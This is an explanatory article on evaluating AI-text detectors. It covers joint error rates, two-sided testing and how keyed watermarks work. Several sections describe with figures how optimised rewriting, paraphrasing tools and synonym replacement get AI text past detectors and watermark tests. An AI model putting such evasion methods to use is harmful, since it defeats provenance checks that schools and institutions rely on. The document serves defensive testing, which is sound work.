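An opponent may train against one detector and then face another. Wang, Shen and colleagues used four other detectors to score the texts that DEPO had optimised against MAGE. The share that passed as human rose from 47% to 92% for Binoculars, from 53% to 91% for Fast-DetectGPT, from 32% to 58% for an OpenAI RoBERTa classifier, and from 28% to 36% for RADAR.

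Only part of this evasion is transfer from training against MAGE. Plain paraphrasing, with no detector involved, got 74% of texts past Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT and 47% past RoBERTa. Testers need this baseline to separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of rewording alone.

The result also depends on which detector supplies the training score. On a different collection of texts, a model trained against MAGE got 86% of its rewrites past MAGE and 65% past RADAR. A model trained against RADAR got 95% past RADAR but only 19% past MAGE. A tester who had tried only one of these pairings would have been wrong about the other, so it is worth repeating the test with a different detector supplying the training score.

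### Altering the human text as well

Most evasion studies alter only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human writing. But people also correct human writing, translate it or copy it between programs before it reaches a detector. Shill and Nandi therefore applied the same alterations to both kinds of text, a design they call two-sided. They used 1,440 human and 720 AI documents from each of two public collections, and applied eleven alterations to one collection and seven to the other.

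Write H and M for the unaltered human and AI texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ for the same texts after alteration. The two designs differ in one term:

one-sided AUROC compares the scores of H and Mₐ

two-sided AUROC compares the scores of Hₐ and Mₐ

The table gives some of the cases where a detector appeared to improve. The last column is the share of altered human texts that the detector flagged at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

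| Detector and alteration | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, AI text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Binoculars, machine paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, machine paraphrase | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
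| RADAR, translation into another language and back | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |

The gains vanish because the alteration changes the scores of human and AI texts alike. Shill and Nandi measure these changes in units of the gap between the average human and the average AI score. In one case, invisible characters moved human texts 2.3 units towards "AI" and AI texts 1.4 units. If human texts start at 0 and AI texts at 1, they end up at 2.3 and 2.4. The altered AI texts are then 2.4 units from untouched human writing, which makes them seem much easier to spot than before, but they are only 0.1 units from human texts altered in the same way.

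The two collections yielded 162 combinations of detector and alteration. When only the AI text was altered, AUROC rose in 39 of them, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. None of the gains was significant when the human text was altered too, and the two-sided AUROC was significantly lower than on unaltered text in 93 of the 162 combinations.

A change that improves a detector on unaltered text can make it worse on altered text. When Shill and Nandi switched Fast-DetectGPT to a larger pair of scoring models, its AUROC on unaltered text rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the share of human texts it flagged when invisible characters had been inserted rose from 2% to nearly 100%.

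The most severe of these failures are also the easiest to prevent. Removing invisible characters before scoring brought the log-probability detector's false positive rate back to 1%, and collapsing repeated spaces undid most of the damage from extra spacing. But replacing a long list of look-alike letters made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human text. A short list matched to the alteration did not have this effect on any detector. Published results on this kind of alteration depend mostly on whether the researchers cleaned the text, so researchers should report whether they did.

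Cleaning cannot restore words that somebody has replaced. When some words were replaced with synonyms, Binoculars caught 30% of AI texts instead of 74%, and it flagged almost no human texts altered the same way. Two-sided testing matters less for synonym replacement, because the replacement lowers the detection rate without adding false accusations.

### Ordinary editing

In the same experiments, misspellings, dropped articles, British or American spelling, stray capitals and extra paragraph breaks left the false positive rate at 2% or below for all nine detectors. More thorough human editing has a larger effect. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents before and after editing by a professional academic service. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave them lower ones, and heavier editing went with larger shifts. For seven of the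 13, the shifts were big enough to matter in practice. An operator therefore cannot assume that editing will shift their detector's results towards "AI", as Smirnov found for grammar corrections.

Editing by a language model is harder to test for, because testers have to decide what counts as an error. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be about 1%. After a model had polished the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, though some of those authors may already have used AI.

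If a rule bans all use of AI, the flagged texts are correct detections and the rest are misses, but if the rule allows help with language, the same flags are false accusations. Karr and colleagues report the figures both ways and warn against mixing them in a single table of errors. They also asked their model to rewrite the texts to improve the prose, which goes beyond fixing grammar, so lighter corrections might produce fewer flags.

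The tester also has to decide which verdicts count as a flag. GPTZero can label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and give a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a low false positive rate for GPTZero's "AI" label, but the rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results also counted. A school that investigates every "mixed" essay should use the higher rate.

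### Jabarian and Imas, and the policy cap

The detectors in the DEPO and two-sided experiments are openly available, and most are several years old. Commercial products can do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an old open RoBERTa classifier. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from news and novels to résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write passages matching them in topic and length. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

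Testers can compare detectors whose scores have different scales by using a policy cap, which is the highest error rate that an institution will tolerate. A university might decide that a detector may wrongly flag at most five in every thousand human essays. The tester adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses. An institution that worries more about missed AI text can cap that rate instead and compare how often each detector wrongly flags human text.

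They also ran every AI passage through a commercial rewriting tool at its default setting and scored the results. The table gives the range of miss rates across the four language models. The range in the last column also covers the six kinds of text, and its figures were calculated without the caps.

| Detector | AI text missed, 0.5% cap | AI text missed, 1% cap | AI text missed after the rewriting tool |
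|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | 15–95% |

GPTZero missed almost no AI passages when false positives were capped at 1%, but missed all of them at a cap of 0.5%. It flagged the same 0.71% of human passages (about 14) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have scored close to the maximum. A 1% cap allows for them. To meet a 0.5% cap, the threshold has to exceed their scores, which also puts it above the scores of the AI passages. An institution choosing a cap should therefore check the miss rates at slightly higher and lower caps.

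Jabarian and Imas set the threshold for each cap on the same human passages they used to report the error rates, so the rates on new texts could be higher. Their 1,992 passages are also too few to test the strictest cap they tried, 0.01%, because a single false flag amounts to 0.05%. A threshold that meets a cap on unedited writing may exceed it on edited writing, so it would be safer to set the threshold on whichever kind of legitimate human text the detector flags most often.

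The rewriting test did not run any human-written passages through the tool or check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one published example, the rewrite of an AI-written news story about a failed vote in the North Dakota Senate attributed the outcome to "a recent court loss". Excluding rewrites that changed the meaning could raise or lower the miss rates.

### Why tests of commercial detectors disagree

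In independent tests from 2026, the leading commercial detectors caught nearly all plain AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and caught all the AI texts generated with recent models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on 495 passages by 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality flagged 19, nearly all of them fiction. All three missed at most 1% of the passages that models wrote from a simple request. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the passages. For imitations of scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

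Detectors do worse in less controlled settings. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable false positives on text from the social web, and detectors flagged liberal political writing more often than conservative writing. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) reports a University of Florida study in which commercial detectors could not tell a language model's text from human writing after a simple change to the model.

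DEPO's success is compatible with Pangram's resilience in the Chicago test because the two rewriting systems had very different access to the detector. DEPO's rewriter had unlimited use of an open detector's score and trained until its rewrites passed. The Chicago tool rewrote each text once, without using Pangram's scores. A fixed tool also leaves patterns in its output, which a vendor can teach its detector to recognise by retraining on that output. The Chicago result is good evidence about people who used that tool in 2025, but weak evidence about an opponent who can adapt to Pangram.

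A fixed rewriting tool can still be enough to evade detection. Karr and colleagues put their abstracts through a different commercial rewriting tool, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of the AI versions. Pangram's average score on the recent abstracts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, so a somewhat lower threshold would have caught few of them. Running the human originals through the same tool added very few false positives. Pangram flagged 0.3% of the 2013 to 2015 originals after rewriting and GPTZero flagged 1.3%, up from none before. Nobody checked whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, and they were about a quarter longer, so the share that both evaded detection and remained usable may be well below 96%.

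Other figures for the same company's tool are very different. Pangram reported in August 2025 that it caught 90.3% of the tool's output. In October 2026, according to leaderboard data that Wang, Zhu and Chen analysed, seven commercial detectors gave the tool's texts an average 0.13 probability of being human. This was the lowest average among the 11 tools, and the highest was 0.96. The three results do not show a clear trend, because they come from different kinds of text and possibly different settings, and both the tool and the detectors changed between tests. A miss rate for "humanized text" is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the rewriting tool, the kind of text, the versions of the tool and detector, and the date of the test.

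## Measuring whether two checks fail together

An institution that doubts a single detector can run a second one on the same texts. The second adds less if it makes its mistakes on the same texts as the first. If we know only that each detector misses 5% of AI texts, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 5%.

### The joint error rate

Two checks fail independently if one is no more likely to misclassify the texts that the other misclassifies than it is to misclassify the rest. This has to hold separately for human texts and AI texts. In a mixed collection, two accurate checks agree on most texts because both tend to flag the AI texts and pass the human ones, so their agreement is poor evidence of whether they make the same mistakes.

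Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two checks on one kind of text. The share of texts on which both err is

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + r × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

where r is the correlation of their errors. To calculate r, a tester records a 1 for every text that a check gets wrong and a 0 for every text it gets right, then correlates the two lists. The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged. The first term is the joint rate under independence, and the square root is the product of the two lists' standard deviations.

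If both checks err on 5% of texts, the first term is 0.0025 and the square root is 0.0475. With independent errors (r = 0), both checks err on 0.25% of texts. If r is 0.4, the joint rate is 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215, or 2.15%, which is more than eight times the rate with independent errors.

The correlation r can also be low when one check's errors are all shared by the other, if their error rates differ. Suppose one check errs on 1% of texts and another on 20%, and the second is wrong on every text that the first gets wrong. Then r is only 0.20. Studies should therefore always report the joint error rate alongside the correlation.

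### Overlap on unaltered text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the web contains AI text by combining Binoculars with an openly available classifier from Pangram. Its statistical model assumed that the two detectors fail independently. Visokay, Pan and colleagues tested this assumption on human text, using 1.77 million English web pages archived before 2022, when almost any flag would have been a false positive. The detectors jointly flagged 5,278 pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if they failed independently, and the correlation was −0.002.

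On AI text, by contrast, the two detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, a public benchmark consisting largely of text from models of around 2023. Text length did not explain the correlation, which was still 0.26 among texts of similar length. Each detector missed about 28% of the AI texts, so the formula gives a joint miss rate of 13%, compared with 7.6% if the misses were independent. An operator who had tested the pair only on human writing would have underestimated how much AI text gets past both.

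Detectors' errors on human text are not always independent either. In the TOEFL test by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most.

Detectors with a common origin share more of their errors. Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4, a commercial product from the developer of the open classifier, and found a correlation of 0.43 between the two detectors' misses on RAID. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open classifier missed, but only 4% of those the open classifier caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors of AI-generated images, where two versions of one architecture had the least diverse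 errors in the system.

Unrelated detectors can also make overlapping errors because some texts are hard for both. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, Pangram missed 4% of the imitated blog posts, 1% of the fiction and 25% of the scientific writing. GPTZero missed 6%, 2% and 24%. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 10% and 11% gives an expected 1.1% of imitations that get past both. If the errors were independent only within each genre, the expected rate would be 2.1%, because both detectors' misses are concentrated in scientific writing.

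*LLMTrace* (2025) compared how well two detector architectures handled text from different generators. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. Knowing which generators' text one detector handles badly therefore only partly predicts which will cause problems for another.

### A second check on selected drafts

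Correlation matters more once somebody optimises against one of the checks. In the earlier worked example, a writer kept the least machine-like of ten AI drafts, and the detector's true positive rate fell from 75% to 5.6%. Suppose the operator also runs a second check with the same score distributions and threshold, and the writer cannot see its score.

If the two scores are uncorrelated among AI drafts, selecting drafts by the first score doesn't affect the second check's detection rate, so it still catches 75% of the selected drafts.

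The lowest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the two checks' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the same draft's second score is on average half as far below, at about 2.23 instead of 3. That is just under the threshold of 2.33, so the second check catches only about 46% of the selected drafts, even though the writer never saw its score. With a correlation of 0.9, it would catch about 15%.

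The 0.5 here is a correlation between scores. At these thresholds, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between errors, close to the 0.27 that Visokay and colleagues measured for Binoculars and the open Pangram model. Two checks with quite different designs can therefore have errors that are correlated enough to matter.

The relevant correlation is between the two checks' scores on drafts written to the same request. Across a whole collection, the scores might correlate only because both checks score chemistry essays lower than travel writing. That correlation doesn't help a student choosing among drafts of one chemistry essay, because the drafts all share a topic.

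### Rewriting as a common cause

Rewriting can do more damage than selection because it replaces the words that text-based checks measure. Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing as a defence, running human and AI documents through a paraphrasing program before scoring them so that an opponent could not control the final wording. This removed so much information that Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 and the log-probability detector's fell from 0.86 to 0.63. The output reflected the paraphrasing program more than the original writer.

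A common cause of this kind can make two checks fail together even if they are independent on ordinary text, so a test on ordinary text alone would not reveal the problem. Suppose each check independently misses 5% of ordinary AI texts, and a rewriting tool gets every text past both. If one AI text in ten goes through the tool, each check misses 14.5% of all AI texts. If their misses were independent across all AI texts, both checks would miss 2.1% of them, but both actually miss 10.2%, and r is about 0.66.

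Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, measured such a failure across four detectors. They trained a rewriting model against two of them, an OpenAI RoBERTa classifier and Fast-DetectGPT, but not against the other two, Binoculars and MAGE. The table gives the share of AI texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate, in a test on about 15,000 human and 15,000 AI texts.

| Detector | Used in training | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Optimised rewrite |
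|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

These separate rates set bounds on the share of AI texts that got past all four detectors. Before rewriting, that share was at most 15.7%, because MAGE alone missed no more than that. After optimised rewriting, it was at least 90.5%, because the detectors together cannot have caught more than the sum of the shares each one caught.

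Most of this panel was weak even on unaltered text, with a mean AUROC of only 0.79. Besides the 2019 RoBERTa classifier, it included Fast-DetectGPT running on a model of only 2.7 billion parameters and Binoculars running on two versions of GPT-2 instead of its usual, larger pair. The rewrites' average perplexity under GPT-2 was 149, up from 27 for the original AI texts, which probably explains why Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT failed together. Both had an AUROC below 0.1 on the rewrites, meaning they nearly always scored a rewrite as more human than a text written by a person.

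MAGE was the only strong detector of the four, so its fall from 72% under plain paraphrase to 8.9% is better evidence of transfer. But many of the rewrites no longer meant the same as the originals. They averaged 0.32 on an automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, compared with 0.97 for plain paraphrases. Counting only faithful rewrites would probably give a lower rate of joint failure.

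Commercial detectors can fail together too. Karr and colleagues measured how well Pangram and GPTZero agreed on research abstracts before and after a commercial tool rewrote them. They used the rank correlation between the two detectors' scores and Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the detectors' verdicts agree beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

| Abstracts | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
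|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

After rewriting, the detectors failed together on almost every AI text. For the older abstracts, Pangram missed 98.5% of the rewritten AI versions and GPTZero missed 96.0%, so at least 94.5% got past both. Agreement fell because both detectors now passed nearly everything and the few remaining flags were often on different texts, so the drop is not evidence that rewriting made the detectors more independent.

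The agreement before rewriting also needs careful interpretation, because the figures include the human originals. Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, so we can separate the two kinds of text. Pangram missed 19.4% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 44.2%. Assuming that kappa was calculated at the same threshold, a kappa of 0.50 implies that both detectors missed about 14.6% of the AI versions, compared with 8.6% if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.3. This is partly because both detectors had more trouble with abstracts that a model had only polished than with those it had written from scratch.

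Which detectors fail together also depends on the rewriting tool. In a test of 200 texts from one tool, *IdeaLens* (2026) found that the true positive rate of the open Pangram model fell from 89.8% to zero, while that of Pangram 4 fell only from 98.1% to 78.5%. On ordinary text, these two detectors' misses had overlapped more than those of any other pair. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that, after rewriting, the open detectors classified every peer review as human. GPTZero still labelled 87% of one class of AI-generated reviews as AI, and Pangram labelled 45%.

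### Whether good detectors converge

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, propose a general reason why detectors fail together. Developers want few false positives, so good detectors should converge on the same characteristics of human writing. Text that passes one good detector would then tend to pass the others.

A paraphrasing model rewrote AI texts, guided by one detector's score, and eight detectors, two of which look for watermarks, then scored the result. Plain paraphrase reduced the true positive rate at 1% false positives by an average of 30% of its starting value. Guided paraphrase reduced it by 81% to 88%, depending on which of four detectors was the guide. The table shows the results with OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier as the guide. GLTR, in the last row, examines how highly a language model ranks each word of a text.

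| Detector | Caught, unaltered | Caught, plain paraphrase | Caught, guided paraphrase | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (the guide) | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 18% | 12% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 77% | 62% | 14% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| RADAR | 12% | 14% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 30% | 13% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
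| Unigram watermark | 100% | 61% | 29% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32% | 33% | 0.3% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| GLTR | 17% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The transfer is wide, but much of it does not support the explanation that detectors converge on a similar model of human writing. A watermark test does not model human writing, since it looks only for a pattern that the operator put in the text. Plain paraphrase, with no detector to guide it, already removed most of the KGW watermark's detections, so replacing the marked words is enough to explain the transfer to watermark tests.

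RADAR's relative fall also overstates the attack's effect. Its detection rate fell from 12% to 4%, but it was catching few texts at that threshold even before the attack, and its AUROC did not change overall. Plain paraphrase had raised the AUROC to 0.88, so guidance did lower it relative to plain paraphrase.

Two findings suggest that good detectors do not all rely on the same features of human writing. If they did, the best detector should also be the best guide, and transfer should work in both directions. MAGE was by far the most accurate of the four guides, yet guidance from it reduced detection by 85% on average, compared with 88% for RoBERTa-large, which caught only 16% of unaltered texts. *MASH* (2026) found that rewrites optimised against trained classifiers got past Binoculars, while those optimised against Binoculars did not get past the classifiers. Nicks and colleagues also saw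 one-way transfer between some of their detectors.

Other evidence suggests that detectors can fail together. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a rewriting system that was trained on one detector's scores and got at least 99% of its texts past three others. Synonym replacement got 85% of texts past one detector but none past another, so evasion does not always transfer, and wide transfer seems to require a broader change of style. *EASE* (2026) reports more mixed results. For text from one model, its method reduced the average true positive rate across eight detectors from 43% to 20%. The rate fell sharply for Binoculars but much less for LRR, a detector that combines log-probability with log-rank.

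Commercial detectors are a harder test because they are much more accurate on ordinary text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested StealthRL's rewriting model, which had succeeded against open detectors, on GPTZero and Pangram. The model could not make text look much more human to either detector while keeping its meaning.

The same experiments did uncover a weakness that GPTZero and Pangram share. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Xu and colleagues had base and assistant versions of the same models continue the opening sentences of human texts. For Llama-3-8B, GPTZero gave the base version's continuations an average 97% probability of being human, and Pangram gave 99%. For the assistant version, the figures were 30% and 17%. The researchers conclude that the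 detectors respond mainly to traces of assistant training.

The two companies' detectors may therefore have come to rely on the same traces of AI writing, those left by the assistants that most people use. This idea is narrower than Cheng and colleagues' and fits the evidence better. Detectors fail together where they depend on the same traces, but a rewrite that removes those traces may leave others.

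### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem long before AI-text detection. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Engineers calculated the gain in reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

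Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. In the million cases that followed, six programs never failed and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of those cases, two or more programs failed together. The reported test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently.

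In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, yet the correlation between these two sets of failures is only about 0.4.

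Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents from several companies in three programming languages. Among 48 accepted programs, they counted 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using different languages did not prevent joint failures. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

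Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming can be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

Developing two checks separately is therefore only weak evidence that they will fail independently. The programmers had no contact, but they faced the same difficult cases and shared some misconceptions. Detector companies also work separately, but they can use the same public collections of human writing and output from the same few AI assistants. An operator who buys detectors from two companies still has to measure how often the detectors fail together.

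### A table of joint errors

To measure whether two checks fail together, the tester runs both, with fixed thresholds, on three sets of texts, which are human writing (some of it edited or translated), unaltered AI text and faithful rewrites of AI text. For each set, the tester counts the texts that both checks got wrong, only the first got wrong, only the second got wrong, and neither got wrong.

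Suppose that, out of 1,000 unaltered AI texts, both checks miss 20, each misses another 30 that the other catches, and both catch the rest. Each check then has a miss rate of 5%. The joint miss rate is 2%, eight times the 0.25% expected if the checks were independent. Rearranging the formula gives r = (0.02 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.37.

The number of texts needed depends on how rare the errors are. The table uses invented error rates to show how many texts would be enough to distinguish independent errors from errors with a correlation of 0.4.

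| Kind of text | Error rate of each check | Number of texts | Expected joint errors if independent | Expected joint errors if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1% | 3,000 | 0.3 | 12 |
| AI, unaltered | 5% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| AI, rewritten | 50% | 400 for each rewriting tool | 100 | 140 |

Weaker correlations require larger samples to detect. For rewritten text, the joint miss rate (the share of texts that both checks miss) matters more than the correlation, r. If two checks each miss 98% of rewritten texts, both will miss about 96% of them even if their errors are independent. With 400 texts, the tester can estimate the joint miss rate to within about five percentage points. Each rewriting tool needs its own row in the results, since detectors that fail together on text from one tool may not do so on text from another.

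Human text requires the largest samples, because joint false positives should be rare. If a tester finds none in n texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 texts is compatible with a joint rate of 1%, and finding none in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. A sample in which neither check makes an error, such as the 306 older abstracts before rewriting, can't be used to estimate r.

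These sample sizes apply only if the texts are independent of one another. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within websites, probably because page templates triggered the detector. A hundred pages from one site, or a hundred essays by one author, provide far less evidence than a hundred unrelated texts. With three or more checks, the tester should also count the texts on which all of them err, because the results for pairs do not determine that number.

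Multiplying two checks' error rates is most tempting when the rates are very low, which is also when the result is hardest to confirm by testing. Two checks that each wrongly flag one human text in a thousand would, if independent, both flag one in a million. Confirming that would take about three million human texts without a joint false positive. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates required of safety-critical programs. An operator with 3,000 human texts and no joint false positives can claim only that the joint rate is below about one in a thousand, however small the product of the two error rates is.

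## Choosing checks that rest on different evidence

Two checks are less likely to fail together if whatever defeats one leaves the other's evidence unchanged. A second classifier scores the same words as the first, so one rewrite can mislead both. An editing history records how the words got into the document, so rewording them beforehand does not change that record. But evidence from outside the words usually exists only if someone, such as the writer or the company that runs the model, creates it in advance.

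### Style and predictability

The detectors discussed so far, from perplexity thresholds to trained classifiers, need only the finished text. They are the only automatic checks that an operator can use without anyone else's cooperation, even on text from a model whose owner wants to hide where the text came from.

Scores from products such as Pangram measure only how closely a text resembles known AI writing, not how much of it a person wrote, and rewriting the text can lower the score. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples of the habits these products detect: the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly".

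### How a keyed watermark works

A watermark replaces these accidental habits with a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can test for. Google DeepMind published one such method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for its Claude models. The method relies on the model often having several equally good options for the next word. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines the choice, but with a watermark it is determined by the key and the few preceding words.

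A simplified version, with a single round, has five steps:

1. The model assigns its usual probabilities to the possible next words, say 0.5 each to "overcast" and "grey".
2. A program combines the key with the preceding words and uses the result to give each candidate word a 1 or a 0. The same key and words always produce the same digits, but without the key they look like coin tosses.
3. The program draws two candidates at random, following the model's probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
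4. It keeps the candidate with a 1. If both have the same digit, it picks between them at random.
5. The chosen word joins the text, and the program works out new digits for the next choice.

SynthID-Text runs several such rounds, like a knockout tournament, which strengthens the pattern.

To test a text, the holder of the key works out each word's digit from the words before it and counts the 1s, or matches. This requires neither the prompt nor the model. In text written without the key, about half the words match by chance. In the example, the two draws are different words half the time, and the chance that at least one of them has a 1 is then 75%. The rest of the time they are the same word, which has a 1 with a probability of 50%. On average, 62.5% of the chosen words match. More generally, if the candidate words have probabilities p, one round gives

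chance of a match = 1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − sum of p²)

If one word has nearly all the probability, the sum is close to 1 and the chance of a match is close to one half, as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, which has to continue with "Mathematica".

The key leaves the average probability of "overcast" at 50%. The probability rises to 75% where only "overcast" has a 1, falls to 25% where only "grey" does, and stays at 50% where the digits are equal. Google DeepMind also served a watermarked model to some users of Gemini, its chatbot. According to Anthropic, those users' ratings did not differ significantly from those for the unmarked model.

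Longer texts are easier to identify. The table is for text in which every word is a choice between two equally likely candidates, and for an operator who wants a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Words tested | Matches needed for a flag | Average matches in marked text | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 31 | 26% |
| 200 | 117 | 125 | 89% |
| 400 | 224 | 250 | 99.7% |

In real text the model has no free choice for many words, which weakens the pattern, while extra rounds strengthen it.

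On human text, a watermark test's errors should be almost independent of a style detector's. The digits the test scores behave like coin tosses however formulaic the writing is, so the test is no more likely to flag the kind of essay that perplexity detectors wrongly flag than any other human text. This independence can fail when a person quotes watermarked text, or when a phrase repeats and the test counts the same chance match several times.

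On unaltered AI text, a perplexity check and a watermark check may each catch text that the other misses. Raw perplexity catches predictable text most easily, whereas a watermark needs word choices that are hard to predict. This is an inference from how the checks work, so an operator should confirm it by counting the texts that both checks miss.

### What watermark tests have found

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark may be too weak to detect in several cases. Short passages contain few word choices, and factual prose and computer code leave little freedom in making them. If Claude corrects only the grammar in a person's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark. Light editing of Claude's own text probably leaves some of the watermark, but replacing every word removes it.

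A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word of the translation, even though a person composed the essay.

A negative result is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude's text may have no detectable mark after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, or if it came from a model that did not yet support marking. Text from another company's model would also test negative, because that model uses a different key or no watermark.

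OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. It set a target false positive rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's results for passages of different lengths. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives the results of OpenAI's editing tests.

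| Text tested | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

Replacing a quarter of the words removed most of the detections because each replacement spoils its own match and also changes the context used to calculate the digits of the next few words. Suppose that, in the simplified watermark above, each digit depends on the four preceding words. A word then keeps its signal only if it and those four words are all unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the words at random, 0.9⁵ or 59% of positions keep their signal, and if the editor replaces 25%, only 24% do. For a 400-word text,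 detection would fall from 99.7% without edits to about 73% with 10% of the words replaced and 12% with 25% replaced. textGrain uses a different method, but its detection rate fell in a similar way.

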